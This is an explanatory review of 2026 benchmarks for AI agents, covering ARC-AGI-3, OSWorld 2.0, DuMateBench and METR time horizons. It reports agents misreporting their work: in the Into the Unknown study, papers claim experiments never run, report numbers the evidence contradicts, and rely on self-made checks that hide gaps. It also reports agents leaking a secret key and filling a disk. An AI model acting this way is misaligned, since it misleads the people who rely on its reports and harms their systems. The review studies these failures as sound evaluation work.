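If the agent is the model and harness together, as this field usually treats it, then using saved notes counts as learning from experience. The courier agent that writes "warehouse closes at three on Fridays" and stops making the mistake has improved, and where the information is stored makes no difference to the shop's owner. People rely on notebooks too. Notes also have practical advantages over changed parameters, because an engineer can read them, correct them or delete one without disturbing the rest. Training a neural network on new material can overwrite what it learned before, a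 problem researchers described in 1989.

The objection is that storing a fact is a much smaller achievement than gaining a new ability. An accountant with ten years' experience notices things that no list of instructions would mention. Guan and colleagues' results partly support this: skills that agents had distilled from experience gave no average benefit beyond the raw record. Notes also help only if the agent finds them, trusts the right ones and acts on them. Huang and colleagues found that agents sometimes failed to act on notes even when the notes were correct.

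Both sides can accept the gain measure, because it compares the agent's performance with and without its experience and makes no assumption about where that experience is stored. A positive gain shows that the whole agent has improved at these tasks. To show that it has acquired a more general ability, an evaluator would have to test it on tasks whose answers aren't in the notes, ideally in another setting where the same skill applies. Experiments that update the model's parameters would be a useful comparison, but Asawa and colleagues tested only systems that store memory as text.

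### Games without instructions

A designer can also measure learning within a single attempt by making an environment so unfamiliar that the agent has to learn everything there. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) does this with small video games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to select a cell. The player has to experiment to learn what the keys do, work out the rules, guess the goal and then plan how to reach it.

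Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough that random play sometimes solves it, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. To keep players from succeeding by luck, the designers ran random play for up to a million steps and required every level after the first to remain unsolved. They also compared pairs of games. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

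The score depends on efficiency as well as success. The designers count a player's actions on each level and compare the count with a human baseline. An agent that takes 200 actions to finish a level that people finish in 40 doesn't earn full credit. This penalizes trying everything until something works. An agent that scores 60% may have finished more than 60% of the games. A perfect score requires an agent to be as efficient as people on games it has never seen. People can solve every game in the set, though any one person may not solve them all.

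Only moves that affect the game count as actions. The agent can reason for any length of time, call other tools and simulate moves internally without lowering its score, so a high score doesn't show how much time or money the agent spent. Unlike the phone in Gaia2, the games don't change while the agent is thinking.

### One model with two scores

The April revision of *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best model at the benchmark's release in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The ARC Prize Foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July. In September it published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model, and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's context.

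One reading is that the standard harness understated the model's ability. A long game produces hundreds of screens, and an agent that loses track of what it tried twenty moves ago will repeat itself, which lowers its score. On this view, the 99.9% score shows what Astra can do when its memory works as intended. OpenAI describes the model as saturating the benchmark. Customers will also use the model with OpenAI's software rather than with a neutral harness.

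A September 2026 headline in The Next Web gave the opposite reading, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The extra 37 points came from software that other developers' models didn't have, so comparing 99.9% with Opus 5's 30.16% would mix the effect of that software with the difference between the models. The ARC Prize Foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure and says it doesn't claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence (AGI).

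The 62.7% score is clearly better for comparing models, while 99.9% is a legitimate measure of what a complete agent can do, as long as the added software is general. The context management would be an ordinary part of a good agent if it also helped Astra in unrelated environments, but closer to a set of hints if it helped only in these games. Running rival models with equally good context management would show how much of the 37-point difference is particular to Astra.

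The choice of harness can't explain the whole rise, since even the lower score is more than a hundred times the best result at release. Some of the progress could come from practice on similar games. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that such practice raised scores on its two earlier benchmarks, which used static puzzles, because Gemini 3 used the puzzles' code for colours in its reasoning although the prompt never mentioned it. The foundation therefore argues that private test sets should differ in kind from the public examples. That would make practice less useful but wouldn't rule it out.

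Even a perfect score would show only a narrow kind of adaptation. A game takes a person about twenty minutes at most, and outdated notes are far less of a risk to a player who has worked out a rule than to a worker whose software changes between tasks. In ReScopeBench, the same model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 42.1 on the first task after an unannounced change.

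## Completing whole tasks without human help

End-to-end benchmarks usually test autonomous execution, meaning that no person supplies steps, corrections or missing judgement once the agent has its instruction. Before the attempt, however, people have chosen the task, gathered the files and often written a clearer instruction than a real client would. *DuMateBench* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) built its tasks from real conversations between users and an agent. When a user had refined a request over several messages, it merged them into one instruction. The tested agent therefore knows from the start what the original user may have worked out only after seeing a draft.

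Some benchmarks also have a language model play a person who helps the agent during the attempt. The desktop benchmark OSWorld 2.0 includes a simulated user who knows certain facts and shares them only if the agent asks. In AgencyBench, a simulated user reviews the agent's work and lists what is wrong with it. No human takes part in either case, but AgencyBench's agents get much more help, because they don't have to find their own mistakes.

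| Benchmark | Source of the tasks | Length | Help during the attempt | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 handmade command-line tasks | Varies, with a resource limit for each task | None | All tests pass |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 108 desktop workflows, mostly devised by trained annotators | Median of 1.6 hours for a skilled person | Answers to the agent's questions | Every checkpoint passes, or partial credit |
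| AgencyBench | 138 tasks in 32 scenarios, written by 20 researchers and developers | About 90 tool calls per scenario | A list of faults after a failed try | At least 60% of the criteria met |
| DuMateBench | 200 requests from users of the agent platform DuMate | 30 minutes at most | None | No pass mark in the main score, which averages partial credit |

A score of 50% would mean something different on each of these benchmarks.

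### Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench tests whether agents can complete tasks on a command line, such as compiling code, training a model or configuring a system. Each task has an instruction, an isolated computing environment, a set of tests and a reference solution, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). When the agent finishes, a program runs the tests. A model's score is the share of tasks it solves. This is generally an average over several runs of the whole set, according to Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench*.

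The best agents have little room left to improve on this set. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, which covers a version with 28 repaired tasks, lists GPT-6 Astra at 87.4% in September 2026 and reports that no task remains unsolved. Part of Astra's score may come from its harness, OpenAI's own Codex CLI. On the official Terminal-Bench leaderboard, the older GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in Codex CLI and 78.2% in Terminus 2, which works with any developer's model.

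*TerminalWorld* (2026) argues that terminal tasks in benchmarks often differ from what developers do, so a high score may be a poor guide to routine work. The designers of Terminal-Bench have since widened its range of tasks, and version 3.0 requires outputs as varied as formal proofs, musical scores and engineering drawings. They dropped some tasks in version 4.0 because all the latest models solved them in five attempts out of five. Removing easy tasks lowers scores even if the agents stay the same, so Astra's score of 87.4% on version 2.1 is little help in predicting its score on version 4.0.

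### OSWorld 2.0

XLANG Lab and collaborators, in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), test whether an agent can operate a desktop computer through long pieces of office, creative and technical work. In one task, the agent has to submit an expense claim:

1. It reads a guide to the company's old reimbursement portal.
2. It finds the amounts in a pile of receipts, and matches them with emails and bank records.
3. It recovers the employee's details from an earlier claim, because the instruction doesn't give them.
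4. A new email arrives while it is working and changes what it should claim.
5. It finds an inconsistency in the evidence and has to ask the simulated user about it.
6. It reviews the claim and submits it.

A scorer then checks the final state of the files and websites against a list of checkpoints, averaging 27 per task. A task is fully complete only if every checkpoint passes, but the partial score gives credit for each one that does. Fixed rules decide most of the credit, and a language model decides about 12%.

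| Model (June 2026) | Full completion | Partial score | Cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | $7 |

The first three models could send several actions at once, while the others sent one at a time. The agents failed mostly because they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed instead of asking the user, or skipped the final check. They rarely failed because they couldn't click the right button or write code. They also completed a smaller share of the tasks that take people longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take people under 45 minutes, but none of the models in this comparison completed a task that takes more than 163 minutes.

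The researchers also checked some tasks for harmful side effects. One agent could upload a software project successfully but also leak a secret access key with it. Another saw that the computer had 398 MB free, downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway and filled the disk.

### Full and partial completion

OpenAI has since reported a partial score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, about 18 points above Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8%. The earlier figure of 20.6% is not a partial score, so it can't be compared directly with the 72.6%.

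A partial score also doesn't reveal how many tasks an agent finished. If *f* is the share of tasks it completed and *u* is its average credit on the rest, then

partial score = *f* + (1 − *f*) × *u*

For Opus 4.8, *u* is 43%. An agent with a partial score of 72.6% would have completed 52% of the tasks if it also averaged 43% on its unfinished ones, but only 22% if it averaged 65% on them. This difference matters in practice, since GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Opus 4.7 in the June results but completed fewer tasks.

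Comparing one partial score with another is safer, but only if the conditions match. In *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), for instance, the agent can use a command line as well as the mouse and keyboard, and a different model simulates the user and judges the results. *Qwen-CUA* (August 2026) reports 21.2% full completion and a 53.3% partial score for its developers' largest model. That model's lead over Opus 4.8 in full completion is less than one task.

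### Feedback in AgencyBench

AgencyBench's scenarios cover games, websites, other software and research. Each has one to five tasks that build on each other. For example, an agent first creates a simple version of the board game Gomoku and then adds features to it. If its work meets fewer than 60% of the criteria for a task, the simulated user explains which criteria it failed and why, and the agent tries again.

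The table shows pass rates from January 2026, with at most one or two rounds of feedback.

| Model | Up to one round | Up to two rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.1% | 53.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.1% | 37.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.6% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.4% | 9.4% |

*AgencyBench* labels these columns Pass@1 and Pass@2, but even its Pass@1 allows a correction, unlike the usual pass@1. All the percentages are multiples of 1/32, which suggests that they are based on counts of whole scenarios. If so, GPT-5.2 went from passing 9 of the 32 scenarios to passing 17, while DeepSeek-V3.2 gained nothing from the second round.

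These results measure how well agents use good criticism. They would predict unsupervised performance only if the agents could find the same faults themselves. To get the 53.1% result, an employer would have to pay someone to check the work against every criterion, twice if necessary, and explain each failure. That may still be cheaper than having a person do the work, but the agent would still depend on human help.

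### Real requests and unreliable surroundings

DuMateBench has the most realistic requests of the four benchmarks because each came from someone who wanted the result. Niu and colleagues cut the original conversation just before the request and restored the files to their state at that point. Nearly 80% of the tasks combine different kinds of work, such as writing code and producing a report.

The computer was deliberately made less reliable. It lacks some of the software the agent needs. Every 45 seconds, a program may block websites, slow the connection or stop the agent from looking up web addresses. The tool for reading text in images always fails the first time. Old and irrelevant files from the original session stay in the folders.

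The best combination, the DuMate harness with Claude Opus 4.8, scored 0.855 out of 1. A model judge's rating of the work makes up 70% of this score and the share of fixed checks passed makes up 30%, so the score isn't the share of tasks completed. The combination passed 90.9% of its checks, and a task has 6.3 checks on average. If failed checks were independent, it would have passed every check on about 55% of tasks. If all the failures fell on a few tasks, that figure could be as high as 91%.

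The ranking of harnesses also calls for caution, because several of the researchers work at Baidu and the tasks come from DuMate's own users, which may favour DuMate. DuMate beat the four other harnesses with every model, finishing 1.0 to 3.7 points ahead of the runner-up. When the researchers added more misleading files, DuMate lost 1.7 points and the others lost 9.5 to 20.1. The gap between harnesses was largest with Opus 4.8, which scored only 0.582 in OpenClaw.

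Niu and colleagues read 50 unfinished runs each from DuMate and Claude Code. Around 30% had stopped early or run out of time. In one of these runs, the agent made all 20 slides the user wanted, then spent its remaining minutes checking for text that overflowed by a few pixels. It reached the time limit before saving the slides where the user had asked.

### Why good steps may not make a good whole

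An agent that does well on separate tests of reading evidence, planning and calling software may still fail at a job that combines these activities, because small error rates compound over many steps. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, and errors are independent, it completes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

An agent that repairs its errors does much better. If *e* is the chance of an error at each step, *r* the share of errors that the agent repairs, and *n* the number of steps, then

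chance of completing the task = (1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ

If the agent repairs 80% of its errors, the chance of a lasting error falls from 1% to 0.2% per step, and the completion rate rises to 82%. Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps per task on OSWorld 2.0 when it took one action at a time. On a task of that length, the hypothetical agent would succeed 4% of the time without repairs and 53% with them.

In OSWorld 2.0, less than 7% of agents' activity went to recovering from errors and repairing them. This figure doesn't measure the share of errors they fixed, since a repair can be quick. But together with the skipped final checks, it suggests that better error correction could help agents complete considerably more tasks.

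The assumption of independent errors fails in several ways, and the failures don't all have the same effect:

- **Some tasks are harder than others.** Suppose an agent gets 99.9% of steps right on half of its tasks and 98.1% on the other half. Its average is still 99%, but it completes 53% of the 100-step tasks instead of 37%, because its errors fall mostly on the harder half.
- **Accuracy can fall as a task continues.** If it is 99% for the first 50 steps and 98% for the next 50, the completion rate drops to 22%.
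- **One error can cause others.** An agent that misreads an amount at the start of an expense claim can copy it faithfully into every form and still submit a wrong claim.
- **Some errors don't matter.** Opening the wrong folder costs a few seconds, while sending the wrong email may be impossible to undo.

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) reviewed 27 papers on agents' failures and found evidence of falling accuracy. In one study, web agents' success rates fell from 40% to 50% on short tasks to below 10% when the same tasks came after a long history of other activity. The necessary information was still in the model's context, but the agents lost track of the goal and got stuck repeating the same actions.

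A job may also require abilities that the component tests left out. *AgentGym2* (Xi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) requires agents to find suitable tools and clean messy data, work that benchmark designers often do for them. GPT-5 scored 46% overall. GLM-4.6 scored 22% on tasks with complex tool use and 8% on complete data analyses. The tasks differ in other ways too, so these scores don't show how much difficulty the extra work added.

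### Errors that survive the agent's own checks

The repair rate in the formula depends on whether the agent can notice its errors. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on much harder work. Ten scientists, most of whom have worked at US national laboratories, proposed 15 open problems that would extend their own papers, such as finding how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate. For each problem, nine agents had to run the experiments and write a paper.

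The agents received the original paper, its code and data, and a full list of what the scientist required. They had internet access and no time limit. If an agent stopped early, a program restarted it and told it to review its work, for up to five rounds. A submission counted as valid only if it met every condition of three kinds:

- Integrity: the paper matches the code and records, and doesn't claim work that the agent never did.
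- Completeness: the agent has supplied all the required files and records.
- Sufficiency: the research meets the scientist's bar for success.

None of the 135 submissions was valid. Only one was complete, and none reached the scientist's bar. A total of 114 failed the integrity check: 90 had a mismatch between the paper and the code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent hadn't done. GPT-6 Astra passed this check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents never passed it.

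In one run, Claude Fable 5 failed to notice that four of its planned experiments had never started. It meant to test four types of mathematical function at two settings, but the program it wrote to launch the experiments left out one of the settings for all four. It then built its completeness check from the launcher's list instead of the original plan, so the check showed that 41 of 41 experiments had finished. Rerunning the check would have given the same result, so the agent had almost no chance of repairing the error.

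Lee and colleagues found similarly lenient checking in 58 of the 64 trajectories they inspected. In 34, the agent identified a missed requirement but reported it instead of trying to fix it. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, noted that its method performed worse than the existing one on three new materials, then wrote the paper. For any given agent, papers that took longer were no better on average.

All nine agents failed completely, partly because the marking was strict. GPT-6 Astra met 98% of the integrity conditions and 84% of the others. If the pass mark had been 90%, it would have reached the scientist's bar on four of the 15 problems. The agents were not compared with human researchers under the same rules, and some of the scientific targets may be unreachable because nobody had published these results before. GPT-6 Astra also judged every submission, including its own, which could have favoured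 it.

These objections don't excuse most of the integrity failures. An agent, like a researcher, can report honestly that an experiment didn't work, whether or not the target is reachable. A laboratory that used these agents would have to compare each paper with its code and records before relying on it.

### Whether agents follow their own plans

A good plan can't help much if the agent abandons it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write plans for tasks in four existing benchmarks. An ordinary harness then showed the model the plan and let it choose one action at a time. A program checked whether the agent carried out every scorable step in the declared order, allowing extra actions in between.

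On ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, Gemma-4-26B kept to 50% of its plans with four or five steps, 5% of those with six or seven, and none of the longer ones.

The researchers also built three harnesses that enforce a plan. One follows a fixed list of steps, another revises the remaining steps after each result, and a third, called "hierarchical", divides the task into subgoals and gives them to separate workers. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The last column gives the best result from these three harnesses on each benchmark.

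| Benchmark | Plans followed in the ordinary harness | Success without a plan | Success with a plan in view | Success with an enforced plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld | 27% | 44% | 48% | 84% |
| WebArena | 68% | 46% | 47% | 54% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25% | 38% | 36% | 44% |
| Mind2Web (web navigation) | 45% | 6% | 4% | 5% |

Showing the agent a plan without enforcing it made little difference. Enforcing the plan helped greatly on ALFWorld, moderately on WebArena and SWE-bench Verified, and not at all on Mind2Web compared with having no plan. Oota and colleagues also report a 92% success rate on ALFWorld, but with a harness that carries out several candidate plans and picks the best result. That harness gets more attempts than the ordinary one, so 84% is the fairer figure for comparison.

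Even the 84% doesn't show that following the plan helped the agent, because the hierarchical harness that achieved it also splits the work into smaller pieces, which may help by itself. Departing from a plan can also be right, for instance when the agent discovers that a step is unnecessary. The percentages of plans followed are rough, because it is hard to tell whether an agent followed its plan. On 100 trajectories, two human annotators agreed only modestly (a kappa of 0.35), and the program agreed with them about as well.

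### How component scores relate to whole-task scores

Oota and colleagues had a language model rate each ALFWorld plan from 0 to 3, then compared the ratings with the outcomes. The correlation never exceeded 0.18, so the ratings explained at most about 3% of the variation in success.

This result shows that a model's rating of a plan can be a poor predictor of whether the agent will complete the task. It fits the earlier finding by Sun and colleagues that large improvements in written plans produced only small improvements in execution. The result doesn't show that planning is unimportant. In most of the comparisons, the plans averaged above 2.4 out of 3, and if nearly all the plans are good, the small differences between them can't predict much. The judge may also have missed the faults that mattered.

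Albayaydh and colleagues conclude from their review that agents competent at separate skills don't reliably succeed at whole tasks. Their clearest example is TravelPlanner, a benchmark for planning multi-day trips, on which GPT-4 often met individual constraints but produced an acceptable plan only 0.6% of the time. Systems that combined stronger models with external checking programs later reached about 65%. The review included only papers that analysed errors or questioned a benchmark's validity, so it is better evidence of how agents fail than of how often they fail.

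Comparing models across benchmarks also doesn't show whether skill at using documents predicts success on longer work. Four models have scores on both AgencyBench and τ-Banking, the test with a bank's documents, and four is too few to establish a correlation. The apparent relationship also depends on which version of τ-Banking is used. GPT-5.2, which had the highest average score on AgencyBench, came first of the four on τ-Banking when agents had to search for the documents from a command line, but last when the researchers supplied the right documents.

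There is little direct evidence that component scores predict whole-task scores. Examining the component abilities within the whole task could improve that evidence. For each challenge in a task, such as an email that changes the instructions, OSWorld 2.0 records whether the agent handled it, failed because of it, or never faced it. If an agent gives up before the email arrives, the run doesn't test how it handles new information, although its low score might be mistaken for evidence that it does so badly.

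Evaluators could extend this by starting many models at the moment when the email arrives, with all the earlier work done correctly. They could then use each model's success at isolated moments like this one to predict how often it completes the full task. If the predictions were accurate, component tests could replace some of the expensive long runs. If models completed far fewer tasks than predicted, they would probably be failing to connect the steps, for example by forgetting constraints or not checking earlier work.

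## Measuring tasks by the time they take people

On OSWorld 2.0, agents completed a smaller share of the tasks that take people longer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has built a measure on this pattern called the time horizon. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take to do it, that the agent completes at a stated success rate. Unlike a percentage score, which stops rising once a test becomes too easy, a time horizon can keep rising as long as METR can find harder tasks and knows how long they take people. This allows METR to plot models from 2019 and 2026 on one chart.

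### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which has five steps:

1. Collect tasks. The suite that METR introduced in January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions and an automatic scorer.
2. Time skilled people. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person succeeds in 1 hour and another in 4, the task counts as a 2-hour task.
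3. Run the agent. It makes six independent attempts at each task, and reviewers check for attempts that succeeded by cheating.
4. Fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
5. Read off the human time at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂(*t*)

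Here *p* is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*. The left side is the log-odds of success. A more capable agent has a higher *α*, and *β* is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. At the 50% horizon, *H*, the odds are even and the log-odds are 0, so *α* must equal *β* log₂(*H*). The formula then becomes

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β* log₂(*H* / *t*)

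Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a slope *β* of 0.6. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, or log-odds of 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3, so the agent reaches 80% on tasks 2.3 doublings shorter than 8 hours, or about 1.6 hours long. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table.

| Success rate | Length of task for a person |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | 40 hours |
| 50% | 8 hours |
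| 80% | 1.6 hours |
| 95% | 16 minutes |
| 99% | 2.4 minutes |

A flatter slope widens the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported in December 2025 that the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, a record at the time, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.4. Older models had reached about the same 80% horizon, so someone who needed an 80% success rate would have seen little improvement.

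### What an eight-hour horizon does not mean

The hours in an eight-hour horizon measure how difficult the task is, not how long the agent works. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish an eight-hour task in a few hours.

It also doesn't mean that the agent can do a day of somebody's job. METR's tasks are self-contained, and the people it times have little background knowledge of them, like a new employee or a freelancer. An engineer who already knows the software might need far less time. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people and producing work that no program can score. METR says horizons probably differ greatly between kinds of work, so a result in software can't be assumed to hold for law or accounting.

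The parts of a long task also have to depend on one another. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time. METR means work such as debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals another problem and the next step depends on what the agent has already tried.

A model may reliably succeed at some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and reliably fail at others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. If task length alone determined the chance of success and attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would have been all successes or all failures,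 but 83% were.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a chart based on 50% success doesn't address reliability, which he considers the main weakness of these models. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short. Faulty tasks would also matter much more. If 2 short tasks in 100 had broken scorers that rejected correct work, no agent could reach 99%. This explains why the 99% figure is missing, but a buyer who needs that level of reliability still doesn't know how long a task the agent can handle. The 2.4 minutes in the table above comes from extending a curve, so it is much less reliable than a tested result.

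### The November 2026 update

By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy Lee (2026) reports that METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

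Only 31 tasks in the suite took people 8 hours or more. Suppose they all took 16 hours and the slope was 0.6. An agent with a 40-hour horizon would complete 69% of them, and one with an 80-hour horizon would complete 80%. The difference is three or four tasks, so a little luck or a couple of faulty scorers could double or halve the estimate.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November 2026, added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the old suite, and some that are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

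The doubling time is easier to judge alongside METR's earlier estimates. Most of them date from January 2026, when it compared its original suite with Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026).

| Tasks and period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original suite, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Original suite, since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1, since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
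| Original suite, since 2024 | 109 days | 10 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1, since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | About 3.6 months (110 days) | 10 times |

The new doubling time of about 110 days confirms that horizons have grown much faster than the original estimate of a doubling every seven months. It is longer than the January estimate of 89 days for the period since 2024, so there is no sign of a further speed-up. The difference isn't good evidence of a slowdown either, because the two estimates use different tasks and models.

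Small differences in the doubling time change forecasts a lot. If the horizon starts at 40 hours, or one work week, a year of growth at the slowest rate in the table gives a horizon of about 146 hours, which is less than a month of full-time work. A year at the fastest rate gives nearly 700 hours, or about four months.

### Tasks that need judgement

For the update, METR also tested models on work that a program can't easily score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

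METR had used a similar task in September, in its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). One of the five tests was a dataset of rated conceptual arguments. Another was a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. The competition can be scored by timing how long training takes to reach a target, but judging the quality of an argument requires a person.

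One explanation for the weaker results is how developers train models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, so it works best where a program can check success quickly, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to use for tasks such as choosing a research direction, because developers may have to wait months to learn whether the choice was good, and may still disagree about it.

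The result on evaluation design is striking because METR's researchers design evaluations themselves and know what a useful one looks like. But a score of zero is hard to interpret without a human comparison. Most people's first proposals may also be useless, in which case the models could be closer to a competent researcher than they appear. A strict pass mark can also hide differences between models, as it did with the research papers in *Into the Unknown*. The philosophical arguments are firmer evidence of a gap between models and people because people did the same task.

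These results are compatible with a horizon of a working week, because that horizon is for tasks with a checkable result. But they are evidence against applying it to research in general, and so are companies' own figures. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents succeeded at only 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that benchmark horizons at 80% success are more than 30 times too long for such work.

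### How well METR knows the human times

The accuracy of the horizon depends on the accuracy of the human times used to calculate it. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR typically had about four human attempts at a task, and that for 29% of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 it used an expert's estimate because it had no usable measurement. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take 8 hours or more, and estimated the rest.

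The latest time horizons depend heavily on estimates of how long a person would take, mostly because timing people on long tasks is expensive. Four attempts at a 40-hour task take 160 hours of skilled work, and some of the four people may fail. When experts estimate the time instead, they can easily misjudge a week of work by a factor of two.

Several errors affect the measured times, and not all in the same direction. METR thinks its times are probably too long for a professional who knows the project. Leaving out failed attempts may make them too short, because the people who gave up might have needed much longer. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of people from its own circles. A different group of professionals could have been faster or slower.

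Some of these errors would change the horizons without changing the trend. If every recorded time is twice the true time, an agent whose horizon seems to go from 2 hours to 4 has really gone from 1 hour to 2, which is still one doubling in the same number of months. But the trend is wrong if the percentage error grows with the length of the task. Suppose METR records a 1-hour task correctly but records an 8-hour task as taking 16 hours, and the best agent's true horizon goes from 1 hour to 8 in 16 months. METR would count four doublings, one every 4 months, when there were three, one every 5.3 months. An error of this kind is a serious possibility because METR mostly measured the short tasks and estimated the long ones.

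Witkin's other main objection is that the tasks are unrealistic, which METR acknowledges. The tasks in the original study had automatic scoring and no other agents to coordinate or compete with, and they rarely limited resources or penalized a mistake. METR has also scored tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness" found in real work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the average as 3.2 out of 16, with no task above 8. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in the original study. Witkin concludes that the chart is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. That conclusion seems right about the absolute horizons, which could be far shorter in a real office, but it is too strong about the trend. An agent that completes ever longer software tasks has improved at something employers pay for, even if the tasks are tidier than usual.

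### Why the trend is firmer than any single horizon

METR's change of task suite in January 2026 is a useful check. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, many of them because the description was confusing or the scorer was faulty. It also switched to different software for running the tests. The table shows some of the resulting 50% horizons in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets.

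| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

Individual horizons changed by as much as 57%, but the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. This is partly because METR used the old estimates for the three earliest models in both calculations. The trend also covers such a wide range that one error has little effect on it. Going from 3 seconds to 5 hours takes about 12.6 doublings. If the last horizon were 2.5 hours instead, there would be about 11.6 doublings in the same period, so the doubling time would be about 9% longer.

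Trends over shorter periods contain fewer doublings, so they are more sensitive to changes in the tasks. With the new suite, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, and the doubling time since 2024 from 109 to 89. These changes of about 20% are smaller than many of the changes in single horizons, but large enough to affect a forecast. METR attributes them to a slightly different mix of difficulty in the new tasks. The 3.6-month figure is therefore more reliable than the claim that a particular model has reached a horizon of a working week, but it could also shift when METR next changes its tasks.

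### Where longer tasks are no harder

METR's formula assumes that every doubling in length makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the 228 tasks with results from 26 models. They used item-response theory, a set of methods that exam designers use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. Their curve has the form

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β f*(log₂(*t*))

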